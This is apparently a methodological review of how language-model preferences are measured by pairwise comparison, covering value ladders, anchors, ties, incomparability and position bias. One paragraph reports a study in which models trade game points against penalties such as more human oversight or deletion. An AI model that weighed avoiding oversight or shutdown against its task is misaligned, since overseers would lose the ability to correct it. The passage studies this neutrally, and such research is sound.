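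Ajayi and colleagues describe a failed curve as a cycle in which T4 beats T3, T3 beats the alternative and the alternative beats T4. This requires the win rate to fall from above 50% to below it, which many dips don't do. A fall from 90% to 80%, for example, is a crossing only in the weak form. Strict monotonicity counts both cases as failures, so the 40% of curves that fail is an upper limit on the share with a real contradiction between neighbouring tiers. Ajayi and colleagues define two measures that would help separate trivial dips from serious ones, a bootstrap probability that a curve is monotone and a count of statistically significant reversals, but publish results for neither.

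*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's judgements about which of two moral principles is worse to violate fit one fixed order of seven principles. Its hypothesis allows for some error. The lenient version requires the model to follow the order at least half the time on every pair, and the strict version requires at least 90%. A fall from 90% to 80% would still meet the lenient standard.

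As with any anchors, a dip counts as a contradiction only if the model accepts the order of the tiers. Ajayi and colleagues argue that the high within-ladder accuracy rules out confusion about that order, but an average of 97.3% still leaves about one wrong answer in the 42 for each ladder. The model got every answer right in 817 of 1,500 combinations of model and ladder, so in the other 46% it gave at least one answer that contradicted the intended order. Some of those errors are probably position bias on a close pair, but others may be inverted anchors. The share of perfect ladders also varies widely, from 85 in 100 for GPT-5.4 with reasoning to 12 in 100 for the small Ministral 3B. Counting only steps where the model accepted the order both times would give a cleaner test.

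Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring tiers, and propose comparing how distinct the tiers seem to people and to models. This check is more important because language models helped write and audit the ladders. Opus 4.6 set the order of the tiers and GPT-5.5 confirmed it. Opus 4.6 also has the highest score for strict monotonicity. It may rank its own phrasing more easily, although it did no better than several other models at within-ladder comparisons.

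### Flat curves

A flat curve also passes. If a model would save the alligator whatever the degree of happiness, the happiness option's win rate is zero at all seven tiers, which is consistent. But a flat curve gives no evidence that the model can rank the seven versions.

Flat curves partly explain the highest scores in the table. With reasoning on, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves never fell, but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22% never fell but also didn't rise significantly. By contrast, only 25.3% of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves without reasoning never fell, but 86.1% rose significantly, so at least 61% rose overall but dipped on the way. Across the 16 configurations, strict monotonicity and the share of rising curves correlate at about −0.5. A high monotonicity score can mean that a model tracks the tiers carefully, or that its preference between the two topics is so strong that the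 tier hardly matters. GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning has the most convincing combination, with 79.5% of its curves never falling and 79.1% rising significantly.

### Reasoning and size

The clearest comparison is within the GPT-5.4 family, which OpenAI offers in three sizes.

| Model | Reasoning | Strict monotonicity | Rising curves | Within-ladder accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 25.3% | 86.1% | 95.8% |
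| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 58.2% | 76.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 54.1% | 82.3% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 74.3% | 70.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 41.3% | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 58.6% | 66.3% | 99.4% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 33 points in Nano, 20 in Mini and 17 in the full model. Nano with reasoning did better than the full model without it. But the share of rising curves fell by 9 to 12 points at every model size, so part of the gain may come from more flat curves. The predictive test suggests the same. Reasoning raised Nano's AUC by 0.089, but it also raised the AUC with shuffled tiers by 0.064, so most of the improvement came from choices that depended more predictably on the alternative, regardless of tier.

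The evidence that reasoning helps is strong for one family but mixed for the others. Strict monotonicity rose by only 4 points in Opus 4.6 and 2 points in Nemotron-3-Super, and it fell by 9 points in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The conditions also differed between families, since the GPT-5.4 models could write at most 150 or 200 tokens when reasoning, while the others could write up to 3,000. The prompt also changed when reasoning was on.

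Size had no consistent effect on strict monotonicity. Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning, and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral 3B, scored about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this. Within-ladder accuracy, however, rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family. That measure is closer to what Mazeika's team examined, since both test whether direct choices between outcomes fit a single order. Scale may improve direct comparisons without making a model more consistent when it compares two unrelated things.

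The lowest score, 10.1%, came from the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that a base model contains many personas, each with its own preferences. However, they scored the base model differently, using the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of sampling answers. If the win rates kept those fractions, exact ties would be rare, and a nearly flat curve that passes in another model would fail here. An appendix attributes the low score to strong trends in the wrong direction, but this conflicts with their finding that 87.4% of the base model's curves passed a test that detects only rising trends.

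Scores also varied by topic. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that random imprecision would affect all topics equally, and that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. But the religion category contains only one ladder, personal freedom has three, and life and species has four, so a few badly worded tiers could account for much of the difference.

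### Other graded tests

Results are much cleaner when the options are described by numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. When one portfolio offered both a higher return and less risk, every model favoured it in every pair after results from the two presentation orders were combined to remove position bias. All twelve models scored 1.000 on the paper's monotonicity index.

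Despite its name, this test differs from strict monotonicity. The model sees the better and worse portfolios together, so the result should be compared with the 97.3% within-ladder accuracy, not the 59.5%. In another test, closer to a value ladder, Buchanan and Foster moved a portfolio in small steps from a worse position to a better one and compared each step with a fixed reference portfolio. All the models scored 1.000 here too, but the index only checks that the preference switches sides somewhere along the path, so it would miss a dip in preference along the way. A simple formula that rewards return and penalises risk provides better evidence of order. It accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in preference strength in the seven models whose internal scores were available.

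In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested trade-offs that might matter to an AI system. The model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points and tries to score as high as possible. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns free time instead. If the penalty matters to the model, it should pick 3 less often as the intensity rises.

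Eight models and six versions gave 48 combinations, each sampled 50 times at every intensity. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of them. Mikaelson and colleagues found what they call meaningful preference coherence, either a gradual response or a clear threshold, in only 5 combinations, and no detectable trade-off in 26.

The last number counts a model that picks 3 at every intensity as showing no trade-off, although that model is doing what the prompt asked, which was to maximise points. Its flat curve would also pass strict monotonicity, and neither label is wrong. A flat curve is consistent with a stable preference for points over everything else, with indifference to the penalty, and with a failure to treat the penalty as real. The unstable transitions, which made up 46% of combinations, are more informative.

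A third experiment is the closest to a scale with anchors because it uses fixed labels of intensity. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, asked ten models which of two people, each described by one act, was morally better. A language model had labelled the 229 acts from −2, for extreme wrongs, to +2, for extreme virtues. Three people independently rated the same acts, and their median rating matched the label for 90% of acts and was within one level for all but one act. Each act appeared in about 15 comparisons per model and received an Elo score.

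On average, the scores follow the labels. Zhang and colleagues picked 20 of the acts as anchors, one for each non-zero label in each of five moral domains. The +1 anchors (minor virtues) averaged about 1,060, almost the same as the midpoint between the averages for the −1 anchors (minor wrongs) and the +2 anchors (extreme virtues), which was about 1,059.5. The anchor won or lost every comparison in 24 of the 200 combinations of model and anchor, and, as expected, most of these (20 of the 24) involved anchors labelled −2 or +2.

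Averages can hide individual anchors that are out of place, and some labels look doubtful. One +1 anchor is a health worker who volunteers to treat highly contagious patients in a deadly epidemic, and another is "A person who enforced a rule". A model that ranked the health worker above a +2 act would violate the tester's order, but the mistake would more likely be in the label than in the ranking. Finding crossings requires looking at single acts, such as one that beats a +2 anchor and loses to a +1 anchor, and 15 comparisons spread over 228 possible opponents are too few to establish many of them.

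### Quantities and qualities

Ajayi and colleagues excluded ladders that vary only in amount, including 17 sums of money from $1 to $100 million. Their results therefore don't cover quantities, which may well be easier for models to keep in order.

One reason is that a tester can change a number without changing any other words. Each tier of the happiness ladder is a new sentence, whose length, tone or associations may push the choice in the wrong direction. Amounts such as 10 and 20 minutes also have an order that doesn't depend on interpretation, unlike words such as "mild" and "slight".

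The steps can also be as large as the tester likes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity and U its utility. They report that it often fits very well. On this curve, doubling the quantity always adds 0.69a, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 700 times less. A ladder that doubles at every tier has clear, equal steps, and one that adds a single unit to a large number would probably produce as many dips as any ladder of qualities. A good fit doesn't rule out dips, however. With a positive *a*, the logarithmic curve always rises, so any reversals end up in the residuals.

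Numbers help only if they measure something. The intensities in *Beyond Mimicry* ran from 0 to 10 but had no natural unit (10 units of free time meant only "the longest time block"), and most combinations showed no trade-off. Seeing both amounts at once may also help. Buchanan and Foster's models could see both returns, whereas a model comparing one tier with an alligator has to judge that tier alone. When two options have no common measure, even a clear improvement to one may not decide the choice. Zhou and Ackerman found only a small advantage for outcomes phrased as numbers of lives. Held-out accuracy was 0.986 for religions, but 0.937 for animals and 0.934 for countries, close to the 0.921 for policies.

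None of these experiments tests the same models on matched ladders of quantities and qualities. A simple test would keep the happiness in the happiness ladder ordinary, double its duration step by step from one minute to 64, and compare each version with the same alligator. If the dips disappeared, the wording of the original tiers would be the likely cause. If they remained, the models would be having difficulty weighing human happiness against an animal's life.

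## Abstract concepts and other items placed below a baseline

A tester who uses a rock or "do nothing" as a baseline anchor assumes that no relevant item belongs below it. That assumption is safe for sentience, the capacity to feel, because nothing can be less sentient than an object that feels nothing. But on a scale of how good outcomes are, "do nothing" marks zero, and harmful options belong below it.

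### Zero points

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks in an experiment that set the task "Do nothing" to zero. Ten of the tasks came from Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. They were the five it had liked most, such as inventing a deep-sea creature, and the five it had liked least, such as writing a guide to making a deadly opioid. A model that would rather do nothing than write the guide should rank the guide below zero, so that ranking is not an anchor-order violation.

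The models answered in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. Each task stayed on the same side of zero for both models and both formats. The distance from zero was much less stable, and for some tasks the confidence intervals for the two formats did not overlap. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two low-scoring tasks, which left fewer comparisons at the bottom of the scale and made the scores there less certain.

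Haiku also ranked "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of two of those tasks. If the scores were additive, two tasks that each rank above "Do nothing" would also rank above it as a sequence. A zero point set with single tasks may therefore not hold for combinations.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) estimates the zero point instead of assigning it to an option. It scores types of conversation by how far models behave as though the experience were good or bad for them. Creative work scores +1.32, and users' attempts to break the model's safety rules score −1.63. Legal work scores +0.13 and nonsensical input −0.04, so moving the zero point by 0.15 would change the sign of one or the other without changing their order.

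Some options may have no clear place relative to zero. In a talk, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou suggested that if any options are incomparable, at least one of them is hard to class as positive, negative or fairly neutral.

### When a concept ranks below a rock

A model might rank "justice" or "the number seven" below a rock on sentience or on moral standing (how much a thing matters morally for its own sake). But if the rock has none of the property, nothing can have less of it.

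The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a floor of zero sentience. It gives the chance that item i beats item j as π_i / (π_i + π_j), where π is an item's strength. If strength stands for the amount of sentience and neither item has any, the formula gives 0/0. The language model still has to answer A or B, and whatever breaks the tie affects the scores. If a rock beats the number seven in 95% of comparisons, the number seven scores ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 points, lower. This gap may only measure how consistently the language model breaks the tie, even though it looks like a large difference in sentience.

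No published study appears to have tested how language models rank abstract concepts against objects. The closest evidence comes from ratings.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 people in the United States rated 26 entities from 0 to 100 on scales including moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly, which is close to moral standing. On that scale, a rock came last, averaging 11.74. A hard drive did not differ significantly from a Roomba vacuum, which scored 18.41. A corporation, the only entity classed as abstract or collective, scored well above all the AI systems, the highest of which reached 35.92.

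People therefore placed one abstract entity, a corporation, far above a rock. But a corporation employs people and can own property, so this is little evidence of where they would place the number seven. The lowest-rated item also depended on the question. A plate scored lowest on the capacity for pleasure and pain (3.64) and on the capacity to do right or wrong (9.33), while the rock scored lowest on the capacity to plan and act (4.01). The rock's score of 11.74 was above zero, perhaps because one of the two questions asked how wrong it would be to harm the entity, and some people may have thought of damage to property or nature.

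Even models' ratings of objects can change substantially. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to rate how far various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. Technology averaged 1.88, natural entities other than animals 2.26, and animals 4.04. When the researchers shifted the models' internal activity in the direction associated with claiming to be conscious, these averages rose to 6.82, 6.99 and 7.54. The gap between technology and animals shrank from 2.16 points to 0.72, so a tester who used inanimate objects as the low anchor would have had very little range left between them and animals.

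### Four explanations

There are at least four reasons why a model might choose the rock over a concept:

- **A tie.** Neither item has any of the property, and the forced choice makes the model pick one.
- **A different question.** The model answers something easier, such as which of the two physically exists.
- **An unclear referent.** "Justice" could mean an idea, a court system or the people whom a court protects.
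- **A real order.** The model does rate the concept lower.

Each predicts a different set of results.

| Explanation | Ties allowed | Asked which has less | Concept reworded | Both compared with a third item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tie | "Equal" | No reliable reversal | Still "equal" | Both do equally well if ties are allowed |
| A different question | The rock | Often the rock again | Changes if the new wording names a physical thing | The rock beats whatever does not physically exist |
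| An unclear referent | "Depends" | Unstable | Large change | Depends on the wording |
| A real order | The rock | The concept | Little change | The rock does better |

No single column is decisive, so a tester needs several of these tests.

### Allowing ties

The best-known example of a neutral answer changing a ranking concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but when a fifth option, "No preference", was added, it chose that option in 100% of comparisons, and every country received the same score. Khan and colleagues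 averaged ratings while Mazeika's team fitted utility curves, but adding the neutral answer clearly had an effect.

GPT-4o may be indifferent between lives in different countries, in which case the hierarchy comes from how it breaks ties. Or it may have learned in training that lives are supposed to count equally. It would then give that answer whenever the scale allows it, but still lean towards some countries when it has to choose. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The lean matters in practice only if the model faces decisions with no neutral answer.

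Abstract values produce many neutral answers too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. For Llama-3.1-405B, a ranking built from forced answers, with no neutral option, had a correlation of about 0.2 with the values the model favoured in a set of concrete dilemmas. The correlation was about 0.7 when the ranking used only the decisive answers the model gave despite having a neutral option. This suggests that many of the forced answers were noise.

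When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices were left to rank the values.

In other experiments, a neutral option hardly changed the ranking. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different kinds of source and added the answer "Can't be answered". The models' preferences among the sources contained no cycles, and 11 of the 13 kept the same order as under forced choice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which measures social bias, found that adding "Prefer not to answer" rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points. When a ranking stays the same after a neutral option is added, it is less likely to be the result of tie-breaking.

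A preference that persists when a tie is available still doesn't prove that the model ranks one item higher, because models may ignore a neutral answer even when it is right. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems in which no option met the requirements. GPT-5.2 correctly chose "none of the above" in 61% of them, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in only 3%. When a valid option did exist, none of the four models tested chose "none of the above". If Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked the rock over the number seven with a tie available, that would be weak evidence that it ranks the rock higher.

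A tester can check for both problems by first offering the neutral answer on pairs where the correct answer is known. The model should call two identical rocks equal and should not call a rock and a dog equal. If it fails on either pair, its neutral answers about justice mean little.

The tester should also avoid inferring ties from other behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's values dashboard, which offers no neutral answer, counts a pair as a tie if the model's pick changes with the order of the options or if the model refuses to answer. This gives indifference, position bias and an objection to the question the same label.

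A comparison involving abstract concepts may need more than one neutral answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two items noncomparable if the standard of comparison does not apply to them, as when the number four and the colour blue are compared for tastiness. If a rock and the number seven are compared for sentience, "neither is sentient" places both at the bottom of the scale. "The question does not apply to numbers" implies that the number seven should not be ranked. A tester has to offer both answers to find out which one the model accepts.

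### Reversing, rewording and a third item

A tester can check a ranking such as "rock above justice" by asking which item has less moral standing. A model that ranked the rock higher should now pick justice. If it picks the rock both times, its answers don't give a consistent order, and it may be choosing the more concrete or familiar item. The tester should also ask the reversed question about a dog and a rock, since a model that gets that pair wrong has probably misread the question.

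Reversing the question misses some substitutions. If the model treats "less moral standing" as "less physically real", it will pick justice and appear consistent. To detect this, the tester needs a third item for which the questions about moral standing and physical existence have different answers. A child who will be born next century doesn't physically exist yet, but many people would say the child matters more than a rock. If the model places the child below the rock too, it is probably answering a question about existence.

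*Value Entanglement* (2026), which reports that some models conflate different kinds of good, uses a similar design. Its sentences vary independently in morality and grammar. People rated a badly garbled sentence about rescuing children from burning buildings 8.38 for morality and −6.73 for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. If a model's moral ratings fall as the grammar gets worse, the model is conflating two properties that people distinguish.

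Rewording an item tests whether its referent is unclear. The tester can replace "justice" with "the idea of justice", "a country's courts" and "people who are treated justly". If "people who are treated justly" ranks near the top and "the idea of justice" near the bottom, the original placement depended on which meaning the model used. Rewording normally shifts any item's rank somewhat, so the tester should also reword the rock, for example as "a grey stone", and compare the two shifts.

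A third item can also show whether the gap between the rock and the concept extends to other comparisons. This is much easier to test with an item level with the rock than with one far above it. Suppose the rock beats the number seven 95% of the time, and a dog beats the rock 99% of the time. If these results reflected real differences on a Bradley–Terry scale, the dog should beat the number seven 99.95% of the time, and telling 99% from 99.95% takes hundreds of trials. A plate level with the rock should win 50% of the time against the rock and 95% against the number seven.

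That result would still not prove a real order, because a tendency to break ties in favour of physical objects would produce the same win rates. The tester has to allow ties too. If the model then rates all three items equal, the 2.9-point gap came from the forced choice.

### Incomparable options and small improvements

Ties are not the only case in which neither option is better. Two options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Philosophers defend this possibility with the small-improvement argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in roughly these steps:

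1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. So they are not equally good.

In Raz's example, a slightly better legal career is still not better than the musical one. Forced choice measures preferences, and the version of the argument for preferences goes back at least to 1958, when R. Duncan Luce published it and credited Howard Raiffa. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes an attitude as "insensitive to mild sweetening" when a person prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, yet has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+.

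Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that it cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness, since "better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that the two are not equal, but argues that they are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par". On either view, slightly improving an option need not make it win more often in a ranking experiment.

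Incomparability might excuse a model that fails a ladder test because its win rate stays flat, but not one whose win rate falls. Suppose a model compares each version of an item on a value ladder with a fixed alternative. The version wins 0% of the time when it is clearly worse than the alternative and 100% of the time when it is clearly better. When the two are incomparable, the model chooses arbitrarily and the version wins some fixed share q. Improving an incomparable version can't make it clearly worse than the alternative, because the original would then have been clearly worse too. As the versions improve, the win rate can therefore rise from 0 to q to 100% or stay the same, but it can't fall, whatever the value of q.

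Chance can still make the observed win rates dip, but those dips should appear in different places when the tester repeats the experiment. A true fall requires q to change between versions. This could happen if a model with no preference tends to pick the longer description and the better version is shorter. The options would then be incomparable, but the win rate would fall because of the model's tie-breaking habit. Ajayi and colleagues' no-reasoning prompt told the model to respond with only "A" or "B", so their results can't show which choices were arbitrary.

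A Bradley–Terry ranking hides incomparability. Suppose A and A+ each win 50% of their comparisons with B, and A+ beats A 95% of the time. With the same number of trials for each pair, the fitted order is A+, B, A. The scores predict that A+ beats B 66% of the time and that B beats A equally often, even though the language model has no preference in either pair.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that behavioural data rarely distinguish incommensurability, its term for this relation, from equality or uncertainty. Small improvements help to test for equality. If A and B are exactly equal, A+ should beat B almost as reliably as it beats A, so a win rate against B that stays at 50% counts against equality. The direct comparison of A+ with A is essential, because the win rate will also stay at 50% if the model doesn't detect the improvement. Improving B instead gives a second check,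 since B+ should beat A no more often than B does if the two items are incommensurable. Uncertainty about how A compares with B is harder to rule out, because it may produce the same pattern of answers as incommensurability.

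## Random error and position bias

Many crossings come from random error or from position bias. Both are most likely to change the winner when two items are close on the scale.

### Near and distant anchors

Suppose a model's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so that any contradiction is due to chance. The painting scores 0, the houseplant −0.2 and the dog 0.2. If the tester asks about each pair once, the painting beats the dog 45% of the time and loses to the houseplant 45% of the time. A strong crossing occurs when both of these happen and the dog also beats the houseplant, which is about 12% of the time. If the houseplant scores −2 and the dog 2, a strong crossing occurs 1.4% of the time.

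Repeated trials widen the difference. With 20 trials per pair, the majority results still form a strong crossing in about 5% of experiments when the anchors are close, but in fewer than one in ten billion when they are far apart.

The painting's own score turns out not to matter. It cancels when the tester adds up the log-odds of its two comparisons:

P(x loses to H and beats M) / P(x beats H and loses to M) = exp(s_H − s_M)

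The expected pair of results is therefore 1.5 times as likely as the crossing when the anchors are near each other, and 55 times as likely when they are distant. Only the distance between the two anchors determines how strongly a crossing counts against the scale. The tester should estimate that distance from direct comparisons of the two anchors, because including the crossing would distort the estimate.

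*Pair Difficulty Matters* makes the same argument about single comparisons. Reversing a choice between close items barely changes how well a Bradley–Terry model fits, while a reversal between distant items is strong evidence of a mistake. The study tested six small judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 graded student essays. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 mini picked the same text in both orders for 66% of the readability pairs in the quarter closest in the teachers' ranking, and for 96% of those in the quarter furthest apart. All the other judges were also more consistent on distant pairs, on both sets of texts.

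Inconsistency on close pairs did little damage to the rankings. Gemma-3-4B gave the same answer in both orders for only 22% of the readability pairs, but its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, and its ranking correlated at 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and at 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Twelve points from six models is a small sample, but a simulation in the same study supports the result. The simulated judges all agreed with people on 60% of pairs, and those that made more of their errors on distant pairs produced worse rankings.

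### Estimating the error rate without an answer key

A tester can estimate how often a judge errs without knowing any of the right answers. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, assumes that one text in each pair is better and that the judge picks the other with probability e, independently each time. If the judge sees the pair in both orders, its two answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

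P(disagreement) = 2e(1 − e)

If the two orders disagree on 18% of pairs, the error rate e is 0.10. The judge is then right both times on 81% of pairs and wrong both times on 1%, so the two orders can agree on a wrong answer. "Wrong" here means contrary to a single underlying ranking, which need not be a good one; a judge that always preferred the longer text would have an error rate of zero.

Li obtained the published estimates by simulation rather than directly from this formula. For each of 100 texts, Li added up the results against the other 99, counting 1 for a win in both orders, −1 for a loss in both and 0 for a split. A judge without errors would produce the totals 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99, and errors bring these totals closer together. Li simulated judges with different error rates and chose the rate that distorted the totals as much as the real judge's answers did.

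The table gives Li's estimates for four of the five kinds of text. For poems, it also shows how often the orders disagreed and the error rate the formula would imply.

| Model | Poems: orders disagree | Poems: e from formula | Poems: Li's e | Slogans: Li's e | Abstracts: Li's e | Random words: Li's e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39.0% | 0.27 | 0.130 | 0.075 | 0.090 | 0.205 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.8% | 0.07 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.325 |
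| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.8% | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.140 | 0.145 | 0.230 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 0.41 | 0.165 | 0.400 | 0.335 | 0.340 |
| Grok 3 mini | 13.3% | 0.07 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.330 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.7% | 0.06 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.500 |

For poems, Li's estimates are about half as large as the formula's, although both start from the same assumption. This is probably because the assumption is false and errors are concentrated on close pairs. If a judge makes errors only between texts of similar quality, a text in the middle of the ranking loses points against slightly worse texts but gains them against slightly better ones, so its total hardly changes. Errors spread evenly over all pairs would instead pull the best and worst texts towards the middle. A single error rate therefore understates the errors between near anchors and overstates those between distant ones.

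The estimates also depend on the prompt, so an error rate measured with one prompt may not apply to another. Translating the prompt into Chinese more than doubled Qwen's error rate, averaged over the five kinds of text.

Li's second version allows for position bias. It uses one error rate, e₊, when the better text comes first and another, e₋, when it comes second:

P(disagreement) = e₊(1 − e₋) + e₋(1 − e₊)

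Swapping the two error rates leaves the result unchanged, so one comparison in each order cannot show which rate belongs to which order. Li used up to three comparisons per order. For GPT-4.1 mini on poems, the estimated error rates were 0.155 when the better poem came first and 0.100 when it came second, a slight lean towards the second option. Li found larger gaps for Gemini and only trivial gaps for the other four models on meaningful text.

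But this version cannot detect an extreme position bias, because Li only considered error rates up to 0.5. A judge that always picks the first text is never wrong when the better one comes first and always wrong when it comes second, so its rates are 0 and 1. With both rates limited to 0.5, the formula cannot produce more than 50% disagreement, but Qwen's answers disagreed on 100% of the random-word pairs and Gemini's on 88% of the slogan pairs. Qwen's fitted rates, 0.405 and 0.400, suggest almost no position bias, although the model was choosing entirely by position.

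### How position bias creates a crossing

Suppose the houseplant has a score of −0.6, the painting 0 and the dog 0.6, and the model adds 1.0 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The tester always lists the painting first against the dog and second against the houseplant. The painting's log-odds against the dog are −0.6 + 1.0, which gives a win rate of 60%. Against the houseplant they are 0.6 − 1.0, which gives 40%. If the dog beats the houseplant, these results are a strong crossing, and more trials in the same order would only make it look more certain. Averaged over both orders, the painting's win rates are 38% against the dog and 62% against the houseplant, and the crossing disappears.

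At temperature 0, the bias has a larger effect because the model always gives its more probable answer. The 60% chance of choosing the painting becomes 100%, so the painting beats the dog every time even though the model slightly prefers the dog. A tester looking only at the win rate would mistake a near-tie for a strong preference for the wrong item.

If the tester instead chooses an order at random for each pair and keeps it, position bias looks like random error, because it helps an item in some pairs and hurts it in others. But repeating the questions in the same orders doesn't average out the errors.

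The size of the bias varies between models and tasks. In Blumer and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two names 82% of the time and the first of two numbers 63% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash was close to 50% on both. The direction can change too. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, when GPT-5.4 mini's answer changed with the order, it had picked the first option 97% of the time for readability but only 3% of the time for essays. A correction estimated on one task could therefore worsen the results on another.

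Even within one task, the bias may depend on how good the options are. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked models to choose the better of two colours for a child's room or the stronger of two job candidates. They sorted the options into four quality tiers and paired options from the same tier. GPT-4o-mini picked the first colour 98% of the time in the best tier and 21% in the worst. For the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 91% and 2%.

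If this pattern holds for other items, always listing the new item first would stretch the scale, raising items near the high anchors and lowering those near the low ones. The evidence for colours is limited, however, because each model was given only one pair per tier.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent preferences

A model whose choice follows the order may have no preference, or it may have one that the bias overrides. Yin and colleagues separate these cases by asking the same question at two temperatures, with both orders equally often:

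| Preference for A over B | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The model picks A in both orders | A wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | The choice follows the position | A wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | The choice follows the position | A and B each win half the time |

They explain the fragile case with a small example. A model scores A at 5 and B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, it always picks the first option, so A wins half the time although B has the higher score. Raising the temperature adds random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction. B now wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, an average of 62.5%. With the noise, the average win rate reflects the model's preference for B, which its most probable answers did not show.

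Yin and colleagues then tested 12 pairs of colours, one per tier for each of three small models. At temperature 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time for every pair. At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per pair, they showed a statistically significant preference in eight of the 12 pairs. For example, Llama 3 8B chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it chose whichever colour came second, so when that was burgundy, it picked an option that was strictly inferior by its own standard.

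Five of 12 pairs of résumés also showed a hidden preference. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 tests in each domain would leave five colour pairs and four résumé pairs significant, so chance doesn't explain the overall result. Most of the preferences were small, with the favoured colour winning 54% to 56% of the time in five of the eight cases. This is partly because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither option consistently won.

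The method can establish a fragile preference but not indifference, since 600 trials are too few to distinguish a true win rate of 50.5% from one of 50%. It also assumes that coming first gives both items the same advantage. If burgundy gained more from coming first than hot pink did, the average over the two orders would not show which colour the model preferred.

### Consistent answers and changing rankings

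A ranking has no cycles if all the answers in one run fit a single order, but that order may differ in the next run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore treat consistency within a run and variance between runs as separate properties. A judge could also be stable but inconsistent if it repeated the same circular answers in every run.

They measured agreement between two runs with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Qwen's lead over Llama in stability varied. Its τ was 0.93 against Llama's 0.88 for homeless families, but 0.925 against 0.923 for homeless young people and 0.897 against 0.895 for emergency patients. With only two runs for each combination, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

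Rankings varied between runs partly because each run used a new random 40% of the pairs, so the model answered different questions. In a simulation with 30 items, Pokharel and colleagues drew random subsets from one fixed set of answers. The average τ between two subsets rose from about 0.55 when each contained 20% of the pairs to 1 when both contained all of them, while the coefficient of consistency stayed at about 0.86. If a tester finds high consistency but low agreement between runs, asking about more pairs may be enough to stabilise the ranking.

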